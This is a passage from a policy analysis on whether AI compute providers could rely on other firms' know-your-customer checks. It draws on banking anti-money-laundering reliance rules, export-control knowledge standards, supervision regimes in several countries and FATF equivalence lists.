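Suppose that a full check on a company with foreign owners costs a bank €2,000, and that obtaining and reading another firm's file costs €200. The bank saves €1,800. With a penalty of €10 million, the sum is:

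- €1,800 ÷ €10,000,000 = 0.00018, or 0.018 percentage points

Reliance is worthwhile only if it leads to fewer than about one extra penalty per 5,600 customers. That seems like a strong reason for care, and a bank that applied this threshold literally would seldom rely on anyone whose work it had not inspected.

But most bad files never lead to a penalty. The regulator has to discover the error, decide that it was a breach and then decide to punish it. EU member states must impose fines for "serious, repeated or systematic breaches" and allow fines for lesser ones, but a supervisor may well overlook a single mistake. If one bad file in a hundred leads to the full €10 million, each bad file costs the bank €100,000 on average, and the bank could accept 1.8 percentage points more bad files. If the figure is one in a thousand, it could accept 18 points more, and would have little financial reason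 to read the files.

American regulators have proposed to penalise isolated errors less often. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN proposes program rule to fundamentally reform BSA/AML compliance* describes an April 2026 proposal that would concentrate enforcement on banks that fail to establish an effective program. A bank that had established one but failed to maintain it properly would face significant action only for a "significant or systemic failure". This is reasonable, because examiners can waste a lot of time on trivial errors, but it would also lower the expected penalty for a single bad file and give banks less reason to look for one.

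The calculation changes again when a firm relies on the same partner for many customers. If a serious inspection of the partner's procedures costs €45,000, it isn't worth doing for one customer, but the savings on 25 customers would cover it. A bank that shares hundreds of customers with a partner can easily justify the inspection, so reliance should work best between firms that use each other's checks regularly. Repeated reliance also increases the risk, because a partner that misunderstands how to trace owners will make the same mistake in every file. A supervisor could then find hundreds of errors with a single cause and call them systematic.

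The formula leaves out the harm to everyone other than the provider. If a borrowed check lets a military laboratory rent chips, the public's loss might be many times €10 million, but the provider counts only the penalty. Raising the penalty helps until it exceeds what the provider can pay. Finding more of the bad files also helps, regardless of how much money the provider has.

### The same sum with a safe harbour

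Under the American rule, a bank pays for the other institution's mistake only if its reliance was unreasonable or its paperwork was incomplete. If u is the probability that the regulator finds such a defect once an error has come to light, the bank will rely when

S > Δp × u × F

Take the same €1,800 and €10 million, and suppose that u is 5 percent. The expected penalty for an error falls to €500,000:

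- €1,800 ÷ €500,000 = 0.0036, or 0.36 percentage points

The bank can now tolerate twenty times as much added risk. If u were zero, a saving of even one euro would justify reliance, however much risk it added.

The safe harbour also changes what a careful bank spends money on. Without it, the bank benefits from anything that reduces errors, such as repeating every fiftieth check and comparing the results. A protected bank may gain more by paying a lawyer to make sure the contract is signed and the annual certificate is on file, although this doesn't make the checks more accurate. The size of this effect depends on what examiners mean by "reasonable". If they expect a bank to have studied the other institution's procedures, it can't rely on its own paperwork alone.

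The argument for a safe harbour is that strict liability can discourage reliance even when the other firm's checks are excellent. A compliance officer who approves a borrowed file saves the bank €1,800 but could lose their job if the file is wrong. Many officers would therefore repeat the check, and the customer would have to send the same documents yet again. A safe harbour removes that fear by promising protection if certain conditions are met. This seems a fair exchange if a regulator inspects the other firm thoroughly, but not if nobody does.

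### Large and small compute accounts

For compute, the cost of a check has to be compared with the size of the account. Suppose that the Singapore company rents 600 chips from the German provider for a year at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour:

- 600 × $2 × 8,760 hours = about $10.5 million

If a full check costs $2,000, the company's rent covers it in 100 minutes. Prices vary with the type of chip and the length of the contract, but halving or doubling the $2 price would not change the conclusion. Even a check that cost a hundred times as much would take only about 2 percent of the provider's first-year revenue from the company.

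The following figures use the same price, the same $2,000 check and H100 chips. The last column compares the customer's chips with the November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP.

| Customer | Rent | Check as a share of rent | Share of the TPP threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chip for 100 hours | $200 | 1,000% | 0.1% |
| 8 chips for a year | $140,000 | 1.4% | 1% |
| 600 chips for a year | $10.5 million | 0.02% | 79% |
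| 760 chips for a year | $13.3 million | 0.015% | 100% |

Relying on others' checks saves a provider a meaningful share of its revenue only near the top of the table, where the customers are far too small to train a frontier model. A provider with 50,000 small customers would be glad not to check each one. Near the bottom, where governments most want to know the customer, a provider would have little reason to skip its own check to save $2,000.

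Small accounts matter for some purposes. A hacker may need only one server, which is why the 2021 order on cloud customers was not limited to large customers, and a developer could split a large project among many small accounts. But no provider would spend $2,000 checking a customer who pays $200. It would use an automated identity check costing a few dollars, which is all that reliance would save per account. Exempting small accounts from every other check would save more than reliance could.

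An ordinary business account may bring a bank only a few hundred or a few thousand euros a year, but the law still requires a full check on it. Such a customer may be worth having only if the bank can rely on another firm's check. Few compute customers fall in that revenue range while using enough chips to interest a government.

### Delay, language and ownership records

A supporter of reliance can reply that the relevant measure is expertise and time, not the price of a check. The German provider may have nobody who reads Korean or knows what a Korean share register should contain, and it may wait weeks for a foreign registry to reply. The Japanese provider, which signed up the customer two years ago, already has the answers.

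Delay can cost more than the check. At $2 an hour, 600 idle chips lose $28,800 a day, or about $600,000 in three weeks. The loss is smaller if the check runs alongside the negotiations or if somebody else can use the chips in the meantime. If the provider would lose the full $600,000 and the penalty is $10 million, reliance would save money even if it added almost 6 percentage points to the risk of a penalised error. Costly delay therefore makes reliance more valuable, but it also makes liability a weaker safeguard, because a provider in a hurry has much more to gain from accepting a doubtful file.

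Access to ownership records is the better argument. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted US businesses from disclosing their true owners to the government. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that the decision eliminated a database banks had hoped to use in their own customer checks. A German provider cannot use it to look up who owns a Delaware company either, but an American bank that has dealt with the company for ten years may know the owners well.

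In such a case the borrowed check may be more accurate than the provider's own. Δp is then negative, and reliance is worthwhile even if it saves no money. This is probably the best reason to allow reliance for large compute customers. But a provider that cannot trace the owners itself will also find it hard to tell whether the other firm traced them correctly. The provider can ask for the documents behind the ownership chart and have an independent reviewer check a few of them.

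The German provider could also get local knowledge by paying a law firm in Seoul or Delaware to investigate the customer. If that cost $20,000, it would be about 0.2 percent of a year's rent for 600 chips. The law firm would follow the provider's instructions, would ask about the parent's headquarters as well as the beneficial owners, and would not be a competitor. For a large account, a provider should have a reason to prefer an old file made for someone else's purposes. Using the file might be faster, or it might reflect a customer's long history with a bank, which an outside lawyer could not reconstruct.

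### Good faith under a knowledge standard

No law yet makes the German provider an obliged entity, but the US export rules already apply to its chips. Suppose it rents 800 H100s, or about 12.6 million TPP, to the Singapore company. The customer's ultimate parent is in Shanghai, but the Japanese provider's file names a company in Singapore because the provider copied the customer's ownership chart without checking it.

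Under the November rule, the licence requirement for remote access depends on whether the supplier has "knowledge", which includes awareness that something is highly probable. The outcome therefore depends on what the German provider could see, and can differ from the outcome under banking law.

| Why the file was wrong | EU and British reliance rules | US bank safe harbour | Export "knowledge" test |
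|---|---|---|---|
| The other firm was careless, and the relying firm could not tell | Liable | Protected if all conditions are met | Probably no knowledge |
| The relying firm ignored obvious warning signs | Liable | Reliance probably unreasonable, so liable | Officials may infer knowledge |
| The other firm was careful, but an expert forgery fooled it | Probably no failure | Protected if all conditions are met | Probably no knowledge |

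If nothing else pointed to Shanghai, the German provider probably had no knowledge and needed no licence. The knowledge test therefore resembles the American safe harbour but lacks the conditions that justify the safe harbour. The German provider does not need a contract with the Japanese provider or an annual certificate from it, and no regulator has to supervise how the Japanese provider checks its customers.

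The provider can also lose its good-faith defense. If an engineer at the German provider learns in September that the customer takes its instructions from Shanghai, the provider can no longer rely on a file from March. The Bureau of Industry and Security has long warned exporters that an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's, so the engineer's failure to tell the compliance department would not help the provider. The same applies to information in the file itself. If page 40 of the Japanese documents names a Shanghai shareholder and nobody in Germany read that far, the provider would struggle to explain why it did not know.

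A supplier can break some export rules without knowing it. An American supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia unless an exemption applies, such as the one for companies with a US parent. If it ships without a licence because a borrowed file wrongly names an American parent, the bureau can impose a civil penalty for the honest mistake. Good faith might reduce the penalty, much as it would under the EU directive, but would not prevent it.

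The maximum civil penalty can be twice the value of the transaction. For 800 chips sold at an assumed $30,000 each, that would be $48 million. This would outweigh the other terms in the formula if the supplier had to pay it whenever the file was bad. Under a knowledge test, the supplier avoids the penalty whenever the mistake was well hidden, so even a large penalty gives the supplier little reason to look for the partner with the best checks. The supplier may even prefer a partner whose files are short and contain nothing alarming. Choosing a partner for that reason would be deliberate avoidance of the facts, but to prove it an investigator would need something like an email in which the supplier admits the motive.

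The November rule's requirement of "robust due diligence" could close this gap, depending on whether the bureau accepts a borrowed check as part of it. When it revises the rule, the bureau could say that it does, and could adopt the banking conditions, including the relying firm's responsibility for the other firm's mistakes. Without that responsibility, a false Japanese file could give a Shanghai group the use of 800 chips while the German provider honestly believed it needed no licence. The Japanese provider might not have broken a licence requirement either, if it had rented the company only a few dozen of its own chips.

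## Whether the firm that made the check is supervised

If the Japanese provider copied an ownership chart without checking it, the German provider would probably never notice. Banking law addresses this risk by letting a firm use another firm's customer file only if a supervisor can inspect the firm that made it. This gives someone with legal powers a chance to catch careless work before other firms rely on it. The condition is hard to meet for compute because a provider may have no legal duty to identify its customers, and even where it does, there may be no supervisor to inspect its work.

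The interpretive note to Recommendation 17, which CFATF prints with the Recommendation, permits reliance only on firms that are "supervised or monitored", and says that they should have CDD duties as well. A law that nobody enforces is therefore not enough, although the Recommendation's own phrase, "regulated, supervised or monitored", could suggest that it is. The firm needs both a duty to check its customers and a supervisor that inspects those checks. A yearly visit to a data centre by a cybersecurity agency doesn't meet this test if the inspectors test the firewalls but don't look at customer files.

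### What a supervisor can do

FATF expects countries to supervise banks more closely than accountants. A bank's supervisors must keep criminals from owning or running it, and must have the power to inspect it, demand any relevant information, fine it and withdraw its licence. An accountant may answer to a professional body instead, and FATF asks only for "effective systems for monitoring". The body must still keep criminals out of the profession and have penalties strong enough to deter violations. FATF also wants penalties to apply to a firm's directors and senior managers.

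The EU is more exact. Under the European Union's *Article 48 General provisions relating to reliance on other obliged entities* (2024), supervision of the relied-upon firm must be consistent with one chapter of the directive that accompanies the regulation. The main powers in that chapter are in the European Union's *Article 37 Powers and resources of national supervisors* (2024). A supervisor must be able to:

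- verify that a firm's policies and controls are adequate, that the firm applies them, and that it has enough staff to do so;
- inspect the firm on site, investigate it from a distance, and examine one problem across many firms at once;
- compel the firm to produce any information relevant to its compliance;
- order it to correct breaches, fine it, and follow up afterwards.

Supervisors of financial firms and gambling companies must also be able to arrive unannounced, copy the books, access the firm's databases and software, and question the staff responsible. A supervisor of estate agents need not have these powers. If a legislature added compute providers to the list of obliged entities and changed nothing else, their supervisor would not need to have them either. That would be a mistake, because a provider's records of who used which chips are all in software.

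Article 37 also lets a supervisor demand information from a contractor that carries out a firm's checks. It does not give a German supervisor that power over a Japanese company when a German firm has only relied on the Japanese company's file. This difference helps to explain why banking law lets a bank hire an unsupervised contractor to carry out checks but does not let it rely on checks made by an unsupervised firm.

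The German provider could try to get the same protection by contract, insisting on the right to audit the Japanese provider's files and to end the agreement if they were poor. A large American cloud company could probably impose such terms on a small reseller, and its auditors might well be stricter than an overworked government supervisor.

But the two firms share only some of their customers. The Japanese provider would have good reasons to withhold its files on the others, so the German provider could not tell whether a mistake was isolated or habitual. If it did discover a habit, it could end the agreement, but the Japanese provider could then sign one with a firm that asks fewer questions. A supervisor can look at all the files and stop the practice altogether. The supervisor also earns nothing when a customer signs up, whereas both providers earn money and might therefore accept a file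 with little information in it.

Public supervision can be poor too. The directive's preamble, as published by the Council of the EU, refers to "significant variations" in how national authorities applied the previous directive. Two accountants under the same EU rules could therefore have faced very different inspections, and a bank that relied on one of them had no easy way to find out how well that accountant was supervised.

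### Countries that require compute providers to identify customers

#### India

India has a duty much like CDD, which its national Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) created in April 2022 to help investigate hacking. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) cover data centres, cloud companies, and providers of virtual private servers and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's internet address. These firms must record and validate each customer's name, address and telephone number. They must also record the dates and purpose of the hire, the customer's "ownership pattern", the internet addresses allotted to it, and the email address, internet address and time of its registration. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves, which is also the minimum for banks.

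On paper, this covers all three parts of CDD that are open to reliance, but "ownership pattern" means much less than beneficial ownership. CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022) explain that a provider needs to record whether the customer is an individual, a partnership, a company or something else, and brief details of its key managers. A provider in Mumbai could record "private company, two directors" and never learn that a group in Shanghai owns all the shares. The same directions are much stricter with cryptocurrency exchanges, which must collect the documents that India's central bank prescribes for CDD on businesses.

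CERT-In can demand information from a provider, and a provider that refuses commits an offence. The maximum penalty in 2022 was a year in prison and a fine of 100,000 rupees. According to the law firm Trilegal (2023), Parliament has since raised the maximum fine to 10 million rupees. That is a little over $100,000, or about 1 percent of what the drug-design company would pay for 600 chips for a year.

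India lacks routine inspection. CERT-In told providers that it would ask for information only case by case, after cyber incidents. It also said that it would use its penalty powers reasonably, and when a breach was deliberate. A carelessly compiled customer file would therefore come to light only if the customer was involved in an attack. A company that quietly trained a model on rented chips would cause no incident, so CERT-In would have no reason to ask for its file.

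CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) gave providers until 25 September, about three months longer than planned, to start validating names and addresses.

The enforcement so far has concerned VPNs. At the end of October 2024 the Ministry of Home Affairs ordered Apple and Google to remove the VPN app Hide.me from their Indian stores, and more than half a dozen such apps had gone by January. TechRadar's *VPNs are disappearing from India's app stores* (2025) interprets these orders as the first enforcement of the 2022 rules, though the notices did not mention those rules. Several large VPN companies had removed their servers from India in 2022 rather than keep the required records. So a duty can change what firms do even without inspections, at least when the firms sell anonymity and expect to be noticed. Their departure doesn't show whether the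 firms that stayed keep accurate records.

#### China

China comes closest to meeting the supervision condition. The National People's Congress' *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) requires server hosting and cloud providers, among other businesses, to obtain a customer's real identity when signing the contract and to refuse service to anyone who does not provide it. The telecommunications and cyberspace authorities inspect providers for compliance. A provider that fails to apply the real-name rules can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $735,000) and can lose its licence. The managers responsible can be fined up to 200,000 yuan each.

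An older statute overlaps with this one. Article 26 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), as amended, requires "true identity information" from people who sign up for network access, though it does not name cloud hosting. In 2017, Guangdong's telecoms regulator used the original version to make Alibaba Cloud correct failures in registering customers, so Chinese authorities have looked at a cloud company's checks at least once. Since the amendments took effect in January 2026, the authorities can also shut down the app of a company that fails to verify its users, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

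The anti-fraud law requires banks to identify beneficial owners, but requires cloud companies to check only the user's real identity. A Chinese provider's file might therefore be genuine and properly inspected, and still not show who owns the customer. The law also doesn't say how long cloud companies must keep the identity information, while the Cybersecurity Law requires network logs to be kept for at least six months.

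The anti-fraud law also covers resale, though only for telephones. A mobile operator must ensure that its agents register customers' real names, and must write this duty into their contracts. The American proposal of 2024 would have required much the same of cloud companies with their resellers. A firm that buys SIM cards for connected devices and sells the devices must pass the buyers' identities back to the operator. Applied to compute, this second rule would have given the German provider the name of the company in Singapore even when it dealt only with the Japanese provider.

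#### The European Union

No EU law imposes a general duty on cloud companies to identify their customers, although the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires sellers of domain names to verify who is buying. NIS2 also covers cloud companies and data centres. Its *Article 32 Supervisory and enforcement measures in relation to essential entities* provides for on-site inspections, random checks and regular security audits, which are the kinds of powers a supervisor of customer checks would need. But the authorities use these powers to find out whether a provider can withstand an attack, and the European Commission describes NIS2 as fully focused on technical cybersecurity.

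That description comes from the explanation attached to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a bill proposed in June. The explanation lists four aims: more computing capacity, good conditions for building data centres, control over data and continuity of service, and a more resilient supply for the public sector. Finding out who rents the chips is not one of them. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) summarises the main provisions as quicker permits for data centres, national assessments of dependence on foreign suppliers, and common purchasing rules. Unlike KYC, which addresses whether a provider can trust its customers, the bill deals with whether European customers can trust their cloud provider.

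#### Japan, Singapore and Malaysia

Besides banks, Japan's anti-money-laundering law covers businesses that receive post or forward telephone calls for other people, because fraudsters rent these services to hide where they are. A rented server can also hide someone's location, but the law's list of businesses does not include cloud companies. Unless another Japanese law fills the gap, the Japanese provider cannot be a relied-upon firm in the banking sense, however conscientious it is. Japan could follow its own precedent by adding compute providers to the list and telling a ministry to inspect them.

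Singapore and Malaysia already have authorities that know the industry. Singapore amended its Cybersecurity Act in 2024 to cover major cloud and data-centre operators, and Malaysia has required cloud companies to hold a licence since 2022. Neither regime is mainly concerned with who the customers are, but either government could extend its regime to customer checks more quickly than it could set up a new agency.

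### Audits, certificates and licences

Where no supervisor exists, a provider could offer other evidence that someone has reviewed its customer checks, though most of the available evidence was designed for other purposes.

| Evidence | What somebody verifies | Customer checks covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Security certificate, such as ISO 27001 | That the provider manages risks to its information | Not as a rule |
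| Independent audit | Whatever the provider and the auditor agree on | Only if they choose to include them |
| Operating licence | Whatever conditions the authority sets | Only if the licence requires them and somebody inspects |
| Lowest level of the proposed EU cloud scheme | The provider assesses itself | It looks at location and subcontractors |
| US validated end-user status | Security, access to the chips and whether they are still there | In part |

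The proposed EU scheme shows how little a label can mean. At the lowest of its four levels, a provider assesses itself and publishes a statement that it conforms, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). The assessment covers whether subcontractors are subject to "appropriate due diligence", but subcontractors are firms the provider pays, not customers who rent its chips. The EU's planned cloud security certificate, which could have supported the higher levels, had not been adopted when the Commission made its proposal.

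An audit is more promising because the parties can point it at customer files. Suppose that an auditor picks files at random from a provider with thousands of customers, and that a share p of the files are faulty. The chance of finding at least one faulty file among n is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If 2 percent of the files are faulty, a sample of 25 gives the auditor a 40 percent chance of finding at least one, and a sample of 150 gives a 95 percent chance. Reading 150 files takes a few weeks. The auditor doesn't need to sample the largest customers, since even a big provider probably has few enough companies near the 12 million TPP threshold for the auditor to read all their files.

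The formula assumes that the auditor recognises a faulty file. A missing certificate of incorporation is obvious, but an ownership chart copied without checking looks the same as a verified one. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to trace the shares again in Singapore's company register, at least for some of the files. This would cost the provider far more than having the auditor tick off documents.

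The usual auditor also depends on the provider for next year's work. A government could borrow the independence rules that the United States set for laboratories testing chips bound for China, and require the auditor to choose the files itself and report serious failures to the authorities. Such an auditor would do much of what an inspector does, but it still couldn't fine anyone or compel a bank to produce its records, so the government would have to act on the reports. The government would then have created a supervisor that hires out its inspections, which may be a good way to start in a country with few officials who understand data centres.

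By contrast, a licence carries a credible penalty but doesn't show whether its holder is diligent. The threat of losing it can deter a provider more than a $100,000 fine would. The European Union lets its anti-money-laundering supervisors order changes in how a firm is run and, if the firm needs an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it. But if a licence has no conditions about customers, a provider can keep it for decades without checking any.

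In another model, used for accountants, a professional body supervises its members. An EU provision, which Better Regulation reproduces, requires a public authority to oversee the body and make sure it supervises adequately. An association of data-centre operators could apply for the same role. It would know the business, but accountants' bodies have long had the power to expel members, and an association that mostly lobbies against customer checks would not be a natural choice to enforce them.

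### Validated end users

The US validated end-user programme is unusual in that one country's government vets companies in another. Once the Commerce Department approves a foreign operator's application, suppliers can send the operator controlled items without a separate licence for each order. Commerce opened the programme to data centres in 2024. An applicant must describe its security arrangements and customers, and agree to on-site reviews by American officials.

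In January 2025 Commerce divided data-centre approvals into two kinds as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. "Universal" approval was for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States or 18 allied countries, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub, and it limited where they could put their computing power. "National" approval was open to companies from most other places, but not from Macau or Country Group D:5, and it capped their TPP. The November 2026 rule rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, so the two categories presumably no longer exist.

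The programme gives Commerce something like a bank supervisor's power over a data centre in Johor. Commerce can ask questions, visit the site, and cut off the supply of chips if the answers are unsatisfactory, without waiting for Malaysia to pass a law. For an operator that depends on the next generation of chips, losing approval could be worse than any of the fines in India or China.

The programme has gaps as a substitute for supervision of customer checks. Its main purpose is to stop chips from being diverted, so a reviewer who has counted the servers and seen the access controls may have no reason to ask how the operator traced the owners of a Singaporean drug company. An operator that already has its chips, or uses chips it can obtain without the programme, need not apply. And the German provider would learn only that the operator has approval, not what the reviewers found.

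Commerce could close some of these gaps by reading a sample of customer files at each review and stating publicly whether the operator had passed. A provider elsewhere could then treat a pass as evidence that a competent reviewer had looked at the operator's files. A European provider, for example, would be relying on a Japanese company's files because American officials had inspected a sample, and a European regulator might reasonably object that it had no say in what those officials looked for.

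### Checks within a corporate group

Banking law relaxes the conditions if the firm that made the check belongs to the same group as the bank relying on it. Under Recommendation 17, the authorities may accept a group-wide programme instead of requiring the bank to make sure that it can get copies of the documents and to satisfy itself that the other firm is supervised and complies. They may also disregard the risk of the country where the other firm is based if the group's policies deal with it adequately. The bank's other duties stay the same.

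FATF requires financial groups to share information between members and to make sure that foreign branches and majority-owned subsidiaries apply measures consistent with the home country's rules. Authorities must supervise how well the group does this. Under the interpretive note, the home authority needs to understand the policies and controls of the whole group, while host authorities supervise the branches and subsidiaries in their own countries.

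Article 48(3) of the EU regulation turns this into three conditions. The relying firm must use information only from members of its own group. The group's policies, CDD and record-keeping must comply fully with the regulation, or with equivalent rules outside the EU. A supervisory authority in the home member state or the foreign country must supervise, at group level, whether the group follows these requirements in practice. The EU defines a supervisory authority as a public body, so neither the group's own auditors nor a trade association would count.

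If the German provider owns the Japanese one, some of the difficulties between unrelated providers disappear. The German provider can order its subsidiary to hand over its files and to ask where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. It doesn't have to fear that a competitor will steal the customer. It can also add up usage across the group, and so would notice the 19 million TPP that two unrelated providers missed. Many cloud companies already keep their accounts in one global system, and may find this easier than banks whose branches run on different software.

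A cloud company can therefore more or less meet the first two conditions on its own by writing a strict group policy and applying it everywhere. It can't meet the third alone, because it can't appoint its own supervisor.

It is unclear who that supervisor would be. EU law already makes one member state, normally the one where a cloud company has its main establishment, responsible for supervising the company's security across the Union. That state's authority could also supervise customer checks, and it would be the natural choice for a German group. But the European Commission calculates that three non-EU companies control over 70 percent of the European cloud market. All three are American, so the home supervisor for most of the market would have to be a US authority.

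The Commerce Department is the most likely supervisor in the United States, since it already enforces the November rule. But it is used to investigating suspected violations, whereas bank supervisors mostly visit firms that are not under suspicion. Commerce also lacks a detailed standard for judging a group's programme, because the 2024 US proposal on customer identification never became binding.

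Commerce would also need the host countries' help. By the government's account, even Commerce's inspection of Megaspeed involved the Singapore police. A home supervisor that wanted to read customer files at a subsidiary in Malaysia every year would need a standing agreement with an authority there, like those bank supervisors have with one another.

The November rule exempts companies with an American parent, so the US government already treats a group's nationality as a partial substitute for supervision. But having an American parent does not show that a subsidiary checks its customers well. Even a group under bank supervision can fail to see what one of its own offices is doing, as Danske Bank did with its Estonian branch.

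Group terms would also leave out many of the firms with the weakest checks. A reseller in Dubai is by definition outside the group. A data centre that a cloud company owns jointly with a local partner is often outside it too, since FATF's group rules cover only branches and majority-owned subsidiaries. Even a firm that runs a service under the group's brand may be outside the group. In China, a separate company, 21Vianet Blue Cloud, operates Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft tells customers there that 21Vianet may suspend their access if they miss a filing that the police require. If one of those customers later opened an account with Microsoft in Singapore, Microsoft could not use 21Vianet's file on group terms, even though the customer might think it had been dealing with Microsoft all along.

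## Whether the other country's rules are equivalent

A supervisor can enforce only its own country's rules. Suppose Japan required compute providers to record only each customer's name and address, and inspectors in Tokyo read every file. The German provider could then receive a complete, properly inspected file with no record of who owned the Singapore company. To guard against this, banking law includes a test of whether the other country's rules are equivalent, meaning that the rules and their supervision achieve what the relying firm's own country requires.

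### Equivalence, mutual recognition and identical rules

Two countries' rules are equivalent if they achieve the same results, even if their procedures differ. Japan might require compute providers to copy the passports of a customer's owners, while Germany might let them query a government identity database. A regulator could call these rules equivalent because an investigator could find the owners either way. Germany could make this judgment without an agreement with Japan. It could accept Japanese checks without getting anything in return, and could stop accepting them the following year.

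Under mutual recognition, each state binds itself to accept the other's checks. A German regulator that distrusted Japanese files could not refuse them and would have to raise the matter with Japan. Such arrangements are common in product testing. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes the International Electrotechnical Commission's system, in which the bodies that certify products review one another's work and no country may repeat a test, so a government can't use extra tests to obstruct foreign manufacturers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI policies, gives countries credit if their accreditation body has signed one of the main international arrangements of this type. Those arrangements do not cover customer checks, so the credit shows only that a country takes part in mutual recognition.

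Two countries with the same rules may still need to be compared, because they can apply those rules differently. EU member states have had closely related rules for decades, but in 2020 the European Commission admitted that they did not apply them in a fully coherent way.

### The EU's list of equivalent countries

Directive 2005/60/EC, the EU's third anti-money-laundering directive, let a firm rely on customer checks by a bank or professional outside the EU that was subject to mandatory professional registration. That bank or professional had to apply equivalent checks under equivalent supervision, or be in a country that imposed equivalent requirements. Member states had to tell one another and the Commission which countries they thought qualified. In 2008 the member states agreed on a shared list, which was not legally binding.

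The British Treasury published the list that May, with Russia on it. Money Laundering Bulletin's *Dynamic uncertainty* supposed that the Treasury was expecting "snorts of derision" from compliance officers, and added that the United States was also in breach of core parts of FATF's standards. The Treasury told firms that they still had to assess the risk of each customer. In August, the industry group that writes guidance for British firms warned that the directive's concession for banks in equivalent countries was based on a country's legislation "rather than what actually happens in practice".

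The list saved little work for a compliance officer who took both warnings seriously, because the officer would still have had to investigate Russian banks. An officer who ignored the warnings would have treated Russian banks much like French ones.

FATF rewrote its Recommendations in 2012 to make customer checks depend more on risk. The Commission's review of the 2005 directive covered third-country equivalence, among other themes, and called for more attention to how effective the rules were, according to a summary on Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. In 2013 the Commission proposed a new directive that dropped the equivalence approach, saying that exemptions based purely on geography had become less relevant. The 2015 directive introduced a list of high-risk countries instead.

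A list of countries with weak rules commits a government to much less than a list of countries with good ones. Inclusion on the old list meant a bank could treat a country's rules as good enough. A country missing from the new list may have excellent rules, or the Commission may not have looked at it yet.

### Listing high-risk countries

The European Commission's *What the EU is doing and why* says that the first version of the new list, in July 2016, followed FATF's lists, and that in 2018 the Commission adopted a method for adding countries from its own assessments. The Commission argued, in a text that EUbusiness reproduces, that using FATF's lists alone "would fall short" of protecting the EU's financial system.

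The Commission first used that method in February 2019, when it proposed a list that included Saudi Arabia, Panama and four US territories. The governments concerned protested, and the member states unanimously rejected the list within a month. In 2020 the Commission replaced the method with one that involves more consultation with member states' experts and more contact with the countries under review.

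The Commission listed 132 countries for assessment and gave 54 of them priority. It chose the 132 partly on the basis of their economic ties with the EU, the size of their financial sectors, and warnings from Europol and the EU's diplomatic service. In *Answer given by Ms McGuinness on behalf of the European Commission*, McGuinness told the European Parliament that being on the high-risk list was not a sanction. It mainly means that banks must check customers and payments connected with the country more closely.

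In January 2026 the EU's list had 26 countries and still included Vanuatu and Trinidad and Tobago, which FATF had taken off its grey list years earlier. The EU can also be slow to add countries. FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024, but the EU did not list it until August 2025. The EU added Russia on 29 January 2026, less than 18 years after the member states had called its rules equivalent. FATF had suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but had not blacklisted it.

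The European Union's new regulation keeps this approach and gives the Commission 20 days to act after finding that a country's shortcomings threaten the EU. The regulation covers three groups of countries: those on FATF's black list, those on its grey list, and those the Commission itself identifies in exceptional cases. *Answer given by Ms Albuquerque on behalf of the European Commission* promises that the extra checks will be more detailed and tailored to each country.

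Under Article 48, a firm may not rely on other firms in any country that the EU has identified in this way. The EU makes an exception for a firm's own branches and subsidiaries there if they meet the conditions for group-wide rules, because a parent company in Frankfurt can order its Hanoi office to follow EU rules even if Vietnamese law requires less.

Britain now has a different rule. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that since 30 June British firms automatically owe extra checks only on customers and transactions connected with countries on FATF's black list, and the British ban on reliance now covers only firms in those countries. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that FATF left Vietnam on the grey list in October and warned it about slow reform. A British bank may therefore rely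 on a bank in Hanoi if it is satisfied with Vietnam's rules and supervision, but a German bank may not, however good the Vietnamese bank is.

For countries on neither list, the relying firm has to decide for itself whether the rules are equivalent. Under Article 48, it must weigh geographical risk, such as corruption, and any guidance from the Commission, AMLA or national authorities. A large German bank can employ somebody to study Singapore's law, but an estate agent in Leipzig probably can't. Leaving the decision to firms avoids the weakness of the 2008 list, which a careless bank could use as an official excuse. But hundreds of firms then have to assess Singapore's rules separately, and some will get it wrong. It would be better for an authority to publish its assessment of those rules and leave each firm to judge the particular bank it relies on.

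### What FATF's evaluations can show

Both the EU and Britain depend on FATF for much of their evidence. In a mutual evaluation, officials from other countries first compare a country's laws with the forty Recommendations and rate each one from compliant to non-compliant. They then visit the country, interview regulators and banks, and rate how well the system achieves 11 "immediate outcomes" in practice, from high to low. FATF's members discuss the draft report before publication.

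A country with poor results usually has a year to improve. If it fails, FATF agrees an action plan with it and puts it on the grey list, where it stays until a team has visited and confirmed the reforms. The lists can change three times a year, at meetings in February, June and October. In June 2026 FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina, and removed Algeria and Namibia, according to ANI's *FATF Updates High-Risk Jurisdictions List* (2026). Iran, North Korea and Burma are all on the black list, but FATF asks countries to take countermeasures only against the first two. For Burma it asks only for closer checks on customers, Newsroom America reports.

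Trager and colleagues count FATF as a success because 76 percent of countries complied with its Recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. Those figures measure countries' laws, which are easier to get right than practice. FATF's 2022 review found that about half of the countries assessed had adequate laws on beneficial ownership, but only about a tenth were effective at making ownership transparent. The British industry group's 2008 complaint therefore still applies to anyone who reads only the legal ratings. FATF responded to it by adding ratings for practice, and a relying bank should look at those first.

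Critics also accuse FATF of being hard on small, poor countries and gentle with powerful ones. In October 2024 FATF changed its criteria to focus on its members, on rich countries and on countries with large financial sectors. The grey list has included Turkey, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and Monaco. The United States has never been on the list, although the country exempts its own businesses from reporting their owners, so a strict German bank might reasonably trust an ownership file from some grey-listed countries more than one from Delaware.

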